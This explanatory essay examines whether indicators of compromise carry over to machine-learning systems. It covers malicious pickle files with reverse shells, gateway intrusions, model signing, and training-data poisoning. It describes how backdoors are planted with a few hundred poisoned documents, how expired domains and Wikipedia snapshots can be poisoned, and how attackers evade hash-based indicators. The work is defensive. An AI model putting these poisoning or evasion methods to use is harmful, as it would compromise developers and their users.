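# Whether Indicators of Compromise Carry Over from Conventional Cybersecurity to Machine-Learning Systems

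## What an indicator of compromise is, and what it means for a model to be compromised

An indicator of compromise (IOC) is an observable trace, such as a file hash or a server address, that links a computer system to known malicious activity. Security teams at companies and governments share millions of these traces. When one organisation is attacked, it works out what the intruder left behind and passes it on, so that thousands of others can search their own machines for the same traces. Antivirus programs and firewalls both rely on lists of IOCs.

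Those people now have to defend machine-learning models too. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which nobody wrote as instructions or can read as such. An attacker who tampers with a model may leave an ordinary trace while breaking in, or may leave only slightly different numbers. Whether a practice built on recognisable traces can work for models depends on what makes those traces useful.

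### One indicator from discovery to end of life

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of the practice. It is usually cited as RFC 9424, its number in the series of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most of the internet's technical standards. It defines indicators of compromise broadly, as "observable artefacts relating to an attacker or their activities". These include file hashes and addresses, as well as the attacker's software and characteristic ways of working.

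Suppose an employee opens an email attachment and a malicious program installs itself. The program then contacts a server controlled by the attacker, called a command-and-control server, and waits for instructions. An analyst who finds the program on the infected machine can extract two indicators from it, the server's address and the file's hash. The hash is a short string computed from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and the chance that two different files share a hash is negligible.

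An analyst can compute the program's hash in a second, but finding its server's address may take longer. A careless attacker writes the address into the program in plain text, but others scramble it or keep it only in the machine's memory. Some malware computes new domain names on a schedule, so the analyst has to reconstruct the algorithm. Flubot, which infects Android phones, generates 25,000 candidate domains a month. If the program has already contacted its server, the address may also be in the network logs, though encrypted web traffic makes it harder to pick out.

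Paine and colleagues call this stage discovery. In the next stage, assessment, defenders add context to the indicator by recording which group uses it, what part it plays in the attack and when it was last seen. An address without this context is of little use, because the recipient cannot decide whether to log, watch or block it. Both indicators are easy to share because each fits on a line of text. Analysts put them in emails and blog posts, or package them in standard formats that other organisations' software reads automatically.

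Defenders deploy these indicators by loading the hash into antivirus software and the address into a firewall, or into the servers that translate domain names into addresses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs such a translation service for more than 925 public bodies, and in 2021 the service blocked over 160 million of 602 billion requests. Defenders then detect attacks by waiting for a match or searching old logs for one. How they respond depends on the case. A connection to a listed server suggests an infection but doesn't prove it, because the attacker may have hijacked a server that its owner still uses for legitimate purposes. An investigation may turn up more indicators, which go through the same cycle.

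Eventually the attacker stops using the address, or the hosting company gives it to another customer. Defenders should delete the indicator before it produces false alarms, but the right time to do so is uncertain. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) studied the indicators held by a company with more than 300,000 employees. About 70% of the indicators that ever matched anything first did so soon after they were created. First matches for the rest were spread evenly over the whole period, and some took more than a year.

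The company held about 14 million indicators, and only 5,789 of them, around one in 2,400, ever matched its traffic. The practice continues despite this low rate because checking one more line of text takes almost no computing time. Even so, under the cost model that Tostes and colleagues fitted to the data, monitoring is worthwhile only if a missed match costs at least 2,152 times as much as monitoring one indicator for a day. A check that needed hours of computing for each model would have to succeed far more often to be worth running.

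### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army, with long appendices of indicators. David Bianco, a security researcher, noticed that defenders focused on the list of domain names and mostly ignored an appendix on the behaviour of more than 40 of the group's tools. He thought they should reverse these priorities, and in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) he ranked indicators by how much trouble defenders cause an attacker by recognising and blocking them.

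File hashes are at the bottom. An attacker can defeat one by flipping a bit in an unused part of the file. IP addresses, the numerical addresses of machines on the internet, come next, and an attacker can switch to a new one by renting another server or routing traffic through an anonymising service such as Tor. Domain names are slightly harder to change because someone has to register, pay for and host each one, and a new name may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

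Network and host artefacts, the marks an attacker's activity leaves in traffic or on a machine, are in the middle of the pyramid. Bianco's example is a scanning program that identifies itself to websites with a label that is off by one space. If defenders block that label, the attacker has to find out what made the program detectable and fix it, which takes some work even though the fix may be trivial. Tools are above artefacts. If defenders can recognise a program in all its variants, the attacker has to find or write another and learn to use it.

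Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top. These are the attacker's methods, whatever software they use. In one such technique, the attacker steals the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password and uses it to log in elsewhere, without learning the password. Defenders who can spot this in Windows logs catch it whichever tool the attacker uses, so the attacker has to learn a different method. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that an attacker needs under an hour to recompile a program so that its hash changes, a day or two to replace a server, and possibly months to redesign an operation.

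The indicators that are easiest to match are also the easiest to change. An easy match is an exact comparison between two strings, and the string usually records a detail that the attack does not need, such as the precise bytes of a file or the particular server the attacker rented. The attacker can vary such details freely. It is harder to vary what the attack does need, such as some way of obtaining passwords, but defenders cannot look that up in a list. Someone has to interpret logs, and innocent activity often looks much the same.

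So indicators higher on the pyramid stay useful for longer but are less certain signs of an attack. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) offers a procedure for limiting this loss of certainty. The defender looks for observations that occur however the attacker carries out a technique, picks those most specific to malicious use, and then excludes known harmless cases using details that an attacker would find hard to imitate. Adams and colleagues still expect trade-offs, and Paine and colleagues write that the exact relation between pain, fragility and precision needs research.

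Attackers also don't always change the indicators that the pyramid ranks as easy to change. In the data of Tostes and colleagues, hashes stayed relevant for longer than IP addresses, the reverse of what the pyramid would suggest. A likely reason is that old copies of a malicious file keep circulating unaltered, while addresses pass to new users. An easily changed indicator is therefore still useful if the attacker leaves it unchanged.

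### Four tests for an indicator

Four properties decide how much an indicator is worth, and they apply to a model as well as to a laptop.

Discoverability is whether defenders can find the indicator. Counts from AlienVault, an open exchange for threat information, give some idea of how it varies. According to Paine and colleagues, in January 2023 the exchange held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, but only some 27,000 malware families and 631 attacker groups. Anyone with a malware sample can compute its hash, while describing how a group works takes long investigation.

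Precision is how rarely the indicator flags innocent cases. A hash has nearly perfect precision. A domain name is less precise because attackers sometimes hijack legitimate sites, and blocking a hijacked site also cuts off its ordinary visitors. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers 1.52 million domains that security scanners had flagged, and classes 10.7% of them as hijacked legitimate sites. The classification is rough, because a domain counted as hijacked if it was popular or if its registration was at least three years old when scanners first flagged it.

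Fragility is how easily an attacker can change the indicator, which is the pyramid's subject seen from the defender's side.

The last property is ease of sharing. This depends partly on format, and text is easy to send. It also depends on trust, because Paine and colleagues report that organisations strip out context when they share with large or unfamiliar groups, which makes the indicator less useful to the recipient. The recipient must also have something to compare the indicator with. Conventional security meets this condition so easily that people rarely mention it, since every company has files and network traffic. But a company that uses a model over the internet does not have the model's weights, so it cannot check them against an indicator.

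### Known bad, known good and unusual

Security writers often use "indicator" for three different kinds of evidence. APNIC's *Indicators of Compromise and their role in attack defence* (2024), a guide to RFC 9424 from the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counts unusual network traffic and odd behaviour by administrators as IOCs, along with known malicious addresses. This loose usage does little harm in a working security team, but it can mislead when applied to models, because a method that provides one kind of evidence may provide none of the others.

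An IOC in the strict sense is a match with something known to be bad, a trace that someone recorded when examining an earlier attack.

An integrity check tests whether something still matches a known good version. Like an indicator of compromise, it can work by comparing hashes, but a match with the hash that the publisher announced shows that a file is what the publisher released, whereas a match with a list of malware hashes shows that the file is malicious. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, recommend integrity checks for training data that developers download from the web, because an attacker may have bought an expired domain and replaced its contents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want operators to check periodically that the model they are running matches a reference hash.

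Integrity checks detect changes, whether or not they are malicious. A mismatch may come from a damaged download or an unannounced update. If an attacker altered the model before the publisher computed the hash, the compromised version will match. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable version to compare them against.

Anomaly detection flags unusual activity, such as an administrator logging in at night from a country where the company has no staff, without relying on a record of a known attack or a known good version. It can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, which a list of known traces cannot do. However, it produces more false alarms, and skilled people must sort through them. Anomalies identified in one organisation are also less useful to others, since what is strange on one network may be routine on another.

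The borders are not perfectly sharp. Paine and colleagues place techniques that defenders identify through anomaly detection at the top of the pyramid, and an anomaly can become a known bad pattern once somebody has investigated it. Until then, the defender knows only that something is odd.

### What a model is made of, and what an attacker can do to it

A model is a long calculation. Software turns the input, such as a sentence, into numbers, multiplies these by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The last layer produces the output, which for a language model is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The multipliers are called weights, and they are learned numbers that determine what the model does and stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are called activations, and they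 change with each input.

Training sets the weights, and no person chooses any of them individually. They start out more or less random. The training software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Besides the weights, a machine-learning system includes the code that loads them and performs the calculation, the training data (often text from a large part of the public web), and any logs the operator keeps. It also includes prompts, the text the model receives in use, which contain the operator's standing instructions and any documents or web pages the model reads. An attacker can target nearly all of these, and "compromised" means something different for each.

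Malware in the model's files is the most familiar case. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file, and researchers have found such malicious files on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a public site where people download models and datasets). The code compromises the user's computer, but the model's weights may be intact.

Poisoning means planting training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe an image classifier that works normally unless the picture contains a small square of white pixels, in which case it returns the label the attacker chose. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model that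 writes subtly insecure software only when it detects both an American codebase and the name of a particular company. The developer's tests would be unlikely to contain both.

An attacker with access to the weights can also alter them directly, or replace the whole file with a model trained elsewhere. Another route is to publish a poisoned model and wait for others to build on it. Some attacks on the weights or the training data aim only to make the model worse, not to give it hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage, and distinguish it from subversion, where the model serves the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because the model's test scores drop.

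Hostile input does not change a model's weights or code. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. An integrity check on the model would find nothing wrong, and after the session ends, the only evidence may be in the logs.

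Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them does not change them, so the model works as before. In information security, this is a loss of confidentiality, whereas poisoning and tampering are losses of integrity. Any traces of the theft will be in access records and network traffic, where conventional indicators have always been strongest.

### Why weights cannot be read like code

Malicious code may be hard to understand, and attackers work to make it harder, but it consists of instructions with fixed meanings. A backdoor in a login program might be a single line that lets the user in if the password equals a certain string. An analyst who finds that line has found the trigger, the behaviour and an indicator to publish.

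A model can contain the same logic without any such line. Take one unit of a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, which computes

max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5).

The output is 0.5 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a small two-part trigger, and anyone who knows what *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for can read it. In a large model, nobody knows what the inputs stand for. A unit may take in thousands of unlabeled activations from the previous layer, each a mixture of thousands of others. A concept such as "this is American government code" is generally spread over many numbers, which are also used for unrelated things.

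Someone who has all the weights can therefore compute what the model will do with any particular input, but cannot list the inputs on which it will misbehave. Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten fragments. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system", whereas security tools can flag a change to code. They think tests of outputs alone are unlikely to uncover a backdoor, and are more hopeful about methods that examine the weights and activations. Vassilev and colleagues likewise find that scanning model files for conventional vulnerabilities addresses some of the risk, but that poisoned models require new techniques.

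If a weights file is known to contain a backdoor, defenders can still use its hash to identify exact copies. But this hash is more fragile than that of a malicious program, because it can change without the attacker doing anything. People who download a model routinely fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or round its weights to save memory, and either step produces a new file with a new hash. The backdoor may well remain. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training. Looser matching might help, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) discusses measures of similarity as part of a proposal for AI-specific indicators. But harmful behaviour can be present in only one of two files with nearly identical weights,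 or shared by two files with quite different weights.

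## Malicious model files and attacks on the servers that run AI

In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contacted an attacker's server as soon as someone loaded them. ReversingLabs published the file hashes, the repository names and the server's address, as it would for any other malware. Its analysts did not need to examine the models' weights, because the attack relied on the file format and not on anything the models had learned.

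### Why loading a model can run code

To publish a model, a developer saves it to a file that other computers can load. Many developers use pickle, a module that comes with Python, the main programming language of machine learning. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the model as well as its weights, and Python carries out those instructions when someone loads the file.

Most of these instructions do something harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But one kind fetches a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the legitimate uses, loading a model whose weights are in a separate file. The pickle specifies a function that reads weights and the file it should read, and Python calls the function during loading. An attacker can specify a different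 function, such as the one that passes commands to the operating system. The command then runs with the user's permissions before the user has given the model any input.

Security researchers have warned about this since 2011. In September 2022 Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, which stores only the weight values and gives a file no way to call functions. Pickle is still used, partly because it can store almost any Python object. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Pickle seems to be becoming less common in new models, while old models that use it stay in use. Among the newer models, the most popular one that uses pickle is downloaded 7.2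 million times a month.

Smith and Ingram (2025) report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that in early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited the same weakness.

### Matching the indicators from Hugging Face

The two models that ReversingLabs found each began with a reverse shell, a program that connects out to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a serious campaign, because they did not imitate any popular model. Hugging Face removed them less than 24 hours after ReversingLabs reported them.

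The published indicators were four file hashes, two repository names and one IP address. Most companies already have tools that can match each of them, but a match means something different in each case.

To use the hashes, the defender hashes every model file on the company's machines, including those in download caches and any internal mirror of the hub, and compares the results with the list. This still works after Hugging Face has deleted the originals. A match shows that the malicious file is present, but not that anyone has loaded it. ReversingLabs published hashes of an older type, SHA-1. If the company's inventory records only the newer SHA-256, the defender has to hash the files again, because one type can't be converted into the other.

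Defenders can search download logs and source code for the repository names, since a program that fetches a model from a hub usually contains the repository's name. A match may reveal a download even if someone has since deleted the file. Defenders can also block the IP address at the firewall and search old network logs for it. A match on the IP address is the most alarming of the three, because a connection from a company machine to that address suggests that the malicious code ran.

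These indicators do well on the tests that apply to any indicator. ReversingLabs could read the address out of the file, all the indicators fit on a few lines of text, and the hashes will almost never flag an innocent file. But they are as fragile as their place at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid would suggest. In March 2026, halaali198's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reported another malicious pickle that opened a reverse shell. It came from a different repository, contacted a different server and had a different hash, so none of the 2025 indicators would have caught it. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

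The March file was presented as a language model but was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model's weights. Anyone checking file sizes could have noticed this without knowing about any earlier attack, but an attacker can easily avoid the mismatch by adding real weights.

### Looking for what the file does

Both cases involved a pickle file that starts a shell and connects to an outside machine. An attack of this type needs a way to run commands whichever server the attacker uses, so defenders also scan pickle files for the functions they would call. This kind of indicator is higher on the pyramid but less precise, because harmless models call some of the same functions.

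Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it managed to scan. They also inspected by hand the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the popular repositories they surveyed, and found that all 21 were harmless. Most were image-recognition models whose files used a general-purpose Python function to rebuild the model. Attackers can use the same function, so its name was a poor indicator of whether a file was malicious, which depended on what the file did with the function.

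DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows the instructions in a pickle without executing the dangerous ones. A language model then judges from the relevant part of the record whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else. In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but at the same rate DITTO would raise more than 60 false alarms on the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted in the popular repositories alone, and a person would still have to check each one.

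Defenders can also avoid the problem by restricting what a pickle may do. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, now refuses by default to load pickles that call functions outside an approved list. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they examined contained a model that this restriction blocks, and some libraries switch it off for that reason. Their tool, PickleBall, derives a separate list for each library from that library's source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Converting everything to safetensors would be simpler still, and a company that accepts only safetensors files has little need for indicators of malicious pickles.

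### Attacks on gateways

An attacker can also break into the servers around the model files without tampering with the files. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three such intrusions that Microsoft investigated.

The first victim was running LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to outside model providers. The gateway holds API keys, secret strings that identify a paying customer to a provider. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers came in through the gateway, which was reachable from the internet. They probably combined two known flaws, one that lets a logged-in user run commands on the server and another that can let an outsider skip the login. They copied the provider keys and a database password from the gateway's settings, then used the password to copy more keys from the database. They added their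 own login key to an account on the server so they could get back in. They also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency and deleted scheduled jobs that rival miners had left there.

The second case involved RAGFlow, software that finds relevant documents and supplies them to a language model. Microsoft could not determine which flaw the attackers used. They added hidden code to the part of RAGFlow that saves model settings, so that whenever an administrator entered a new provider key, the server sent the attackers a copy. The code suppressed its own errors, and RAGFlow kept working normally.

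In the third case, the attackers probably used a flaw in Kestra, a system for running automated workflows, that let them submit their own workflow without logging in. The workflow collected passwords and keys from other programs on the same machine and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

| Trace | Where Microsoft saw it | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that copy model-provider keys and the gateway's key records | LiteLLM | Yes |
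| Hidden code in the function that saves model settings | RAGFlow | Yes |
| Commands that read secrets from neighbouring programs | Kestra | No |
| A login key added by the attacker | LiteLLM, RAGFlow | No |
| A cryptocurrency miner, or preparations for one | LiteLLM, Kestra | No |
| Connections to servers that confirm an attack has worked | LiteLLM, RAGFlow | No |

The two AI-specific traces differ from conventional ones only in what the attackers were after. Defenders can find both in ordinary records of commands and file changes, and an analyst with no knowledge of machine learning could investigate them. Microsoft does not report that the attackers changed a model's weights in any of the three cases.

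Microsoft published four file hashes and eleven entries for addresses and domains. One of the four files was missing from VirusTotal, a database where security companies share malware samples, so a defender who looked up its hash there before August 2026 would have found nothing. Some of the network indicators are imprecise. Two of the addresses and one domain belong to a mining pool, which many miners share, so a match shows that a machine is mining cryptocurrency but not that this attacker is responsible. The servers that confirmed the attacks had worked are also imperfect evidence, because legitimate security testers use such services.

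Microsoft puts more weight on behaviour. A gateway forwards requests and has little reason to start a command shell, and Microsoft calls the appearance of one the earliest valuable clue in the LiteLLM intrusion. It suggests searching for a gateway that starts a shell or download tool and then reads secrets, and it treats a connection to an unfamiliar server as further evidence. Any company running the same software could use these searches, even if the attacker switches to a different server. They probably work less well for Kestra, because a workflow system is meant to run commands.

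A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere, and the requests look to the provider like a paying customer's. The evidence is in the provider's usage records and on the customer's bill, not on the server the thief broke into. The company can cancel the key once it knows about the theft, but it can hardly publish the key as an indicator for others to search for.

### Signing a model

A user can still check the integrity of a model that nobody has examined yet by comparing the file's hash with the publisher's. But if the publisher's hash comes from the same hub as the file, an attacker who controls the hub can replace both.

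Digital signatures deal with this. The publisher has a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash and was made with the private key. An attacker who changes the file changes its hash, and cannot make a matching signature without the private key.

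Signing files requires a stronger hash function than listing malware does. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who can do this could get a harmless file approved, then deliver a harmful one with the same hash. Such pairs hardly matter for a malware list, because an attacker there wants to avoid a match. Signing therefore needs a function like SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to construct them.

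A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the table used to split text into word fragments. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, recommends hashing each file, putting the hashes in a list and signing the list. The user then checks the signature and hashes the downloaded files, and the model passes only if every hash matches the list.

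Publishers also have to keep their private keys safe. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The publisher logs in, for instance with a company account, and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log, so a company can notice if someone has signed a model in its name.

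Adoption of model signing is incomplete. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that the model hubs of NVIDIA and Google have added support for signing. IBM signs its Granite models, although IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up that check by hand when their servers download a model.

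### What checking costs

One objection to regular checks is the time they take. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that operators should verify a model every time they load it, because an insider could alter it at any point after download. In their tests, hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours.

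Much of the delay comes from the way common hash functions work. They split the file into blocks and process them in order, and each step needs the result of the one before:

*s*ᵢ = *h*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is the *i*-th block, *s*ᵢ is the running result and *h* is a function that compresses its input to a fixed length. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, can do thousands of calculations at once, but here each one has to wait for the last.

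Sentry uses a Merkle tree instead. It hashes every block separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains. With four blocks the final result is

*h*( *h*( *h*(*b*₁), *h*(*b*₂) ), *h*( *h*(*b*₃), *h*(*b*₄) ) ).

Changing any block still changes the final hash, but the GPU can now do all the work within each round in parallel. Sentry uses 8,192-byte blocks, so GPT2-XL has roughly a million of them, and about 20 rounds of pairing reduce these to one hash.

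The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, depending on the model and the hash function, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL. If the 26 seconds refers to the same hash function, Sentry needs about a tenth of a second. Signing adds 8.94 milliseconds. Sentry uses an extra 54 megabytes of memory for a model that takes up 8,623 megabytes. Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs, but their results make it hard to argue that checking a model at every load takes too much time or memory.

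Sentry cannot stop malicious code in a pickle file from running, because it hashes the weights only once they are in the GPU's memory, and the code has already run by then. The hash could still be correct, since the code need not have changed the weights. Users of pickle files therefore also need to check the file itself before loading it, which CoSAI recommends for every format.

Sentry can also store a separate hash for each layer of the model, which narrows down where a change occurred. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) does the same for individual blocks of weights, though only in files under 2 megabytes. Knowing the location helps an investigator decide where to look first, but not whether the change was malicious.

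### What a valid signature leaves open

Whoever uploaded the two models that ReversingLabs found could have signed them, and a check would have correctly confirmed that the files came from that account and that nobody had altered them since. CoSAI says explicitly that a signature is useful only to someone who has already decided which publishers to trust. It adds that if a publisher turns out to have made false claims, users can stop trusting everything else it has signed.

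Trustworthy publishers can also sign something harmful without knowing it. This happened to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it and sent it to thousands of customers. With a model, someone could alter the weights between training and release, so CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. Neither signature helps if the attacker acted earlier, for example by poisoning the training data, because the developer would then unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

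Signatures also cover only the files the publisher included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign a model's weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files, which also affect how the model behaves.

If the attacker on Hugging Face had published a safetensors file with a backdoor in the weights instead of a pickle with a reverse shell, loading it would not have started a program or contacted a server. ReversingLabs found the original models because its software flags pickles that can run commands, and this file would have contained no pickle. Someone who discovered the backdoor by other means could still have published the repository name and the file hash, but the attacker could have made both useless by changing one weight slightly and uploading the model under another name.

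## Poisoned training data

An attacker can create a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data. Nobody can read the backdoor in the model's weights, but the poisoned examples are ordinary text or images, and they are in the dataset before training begins. A developer who finds them can delete them and send copies to other developers. They are hard to find because an attacker needs very few.

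### How few documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The larger models got more clean data, up to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

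Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test whether this worked, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and in these tests an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Attacking the largest model took no more poisoned documents than attacking the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

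Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish on command because this is easy to measure, though not very dangerous. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In separate experiments, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of finished assistants so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

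### What a spot check would find

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about one token in 619,000.

Suppose the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones. The largest model's training set then has about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who reads *n* of them at random finds at least one poisoned document with probability

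1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* = 1/619,000.

A reviewer who reads 1,000 documents has a 0.16% chance of finding a poisoned one, and reading 10,000 raises that to 1.6%. The reviewer would have to read about 429,000 for an even chance, which at a minute each is more than three years of full-time work. For the smallest model's training data, about 20,000 would be enough. Spot checks become less useful as datasets grow, while the attacker's task stays the same.

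A reviewer who did come across one of these documents could easily find the rest, because all 250 contain the same trigger phrase. The phrase would make a good indicator of compromise because it fits on one line, other developers could search their own data for it, and if it is rare, it would flag few harmless documents. But the next attacker can easily choose another phrase, which a search for this one would miss.

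### Datasets that change after publication

Hashes can protect a dataset against changes. Many large image datasets need this protection because they are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The images themselves are left out for reasons of storage cost, privacy and copyright. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the domains on these lists expire. Anyone can then buy them and put different images at the same addresses.

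"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues also bought expired domains themselves and logged the requests, which showed more than 800 downloads of ten datasets that they could have poisoned. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

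Carlini and colleagues proposed an integrity check as a defence. The maintainer computes a SHA-256 hash of each image when compiling the list and publishes the hash next to the image's address. The user's download program hashes whatever it receives and discards anything that does not match. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added such hashes. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

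Adoption of hashes has been patchy. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Two older face datasets had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked the hashes.

The check also discards a great deal of harmless data, because websites resize, crop and recompress their images, which changes their hashes. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

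Because so many changes are harmless, Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks in domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In Conceptual Captions, they searched for visibly different images and found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. Comparing exact hashes gave them two more candidates, but in both cases the registration had lapsed and the same owner had re-encoded the images. They found no sign of poisoning in LAION-400M either.

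Developers of language models mostly avoid the problem of web pages changing, because much of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of pages and records a hash for each. Archived copies do not help if a page is already poisoned when the crawler visits. Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots have the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited articles just before the snapshot could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, because editors would undo the changes too late. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day or so and applying any corrections before releasing it.

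### Poison that is present from the start

An attacker can try to poison training data by posting comments on websites they don't own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages and simulated an attack by replacing these comments with poison. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

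The filters rejected most of the poisoned pages, but only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed either. The filters were removing low-quality text, and the poison was not noticeably worse than other comments. Poison that reaches the dataset must still affect the model's behaviour. When Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, the largest model's preference for that company rose by 19 percentage points at the highest dose. After fine-tuning on clean data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained.

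Some people are already trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, and website owners who object to AI can forward crawlers' requests to it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked a sample by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code. They then ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters developed for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The poisoned code passes because it is well formed, which is what the filters check. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the code, so they did not measure how much harm it does.

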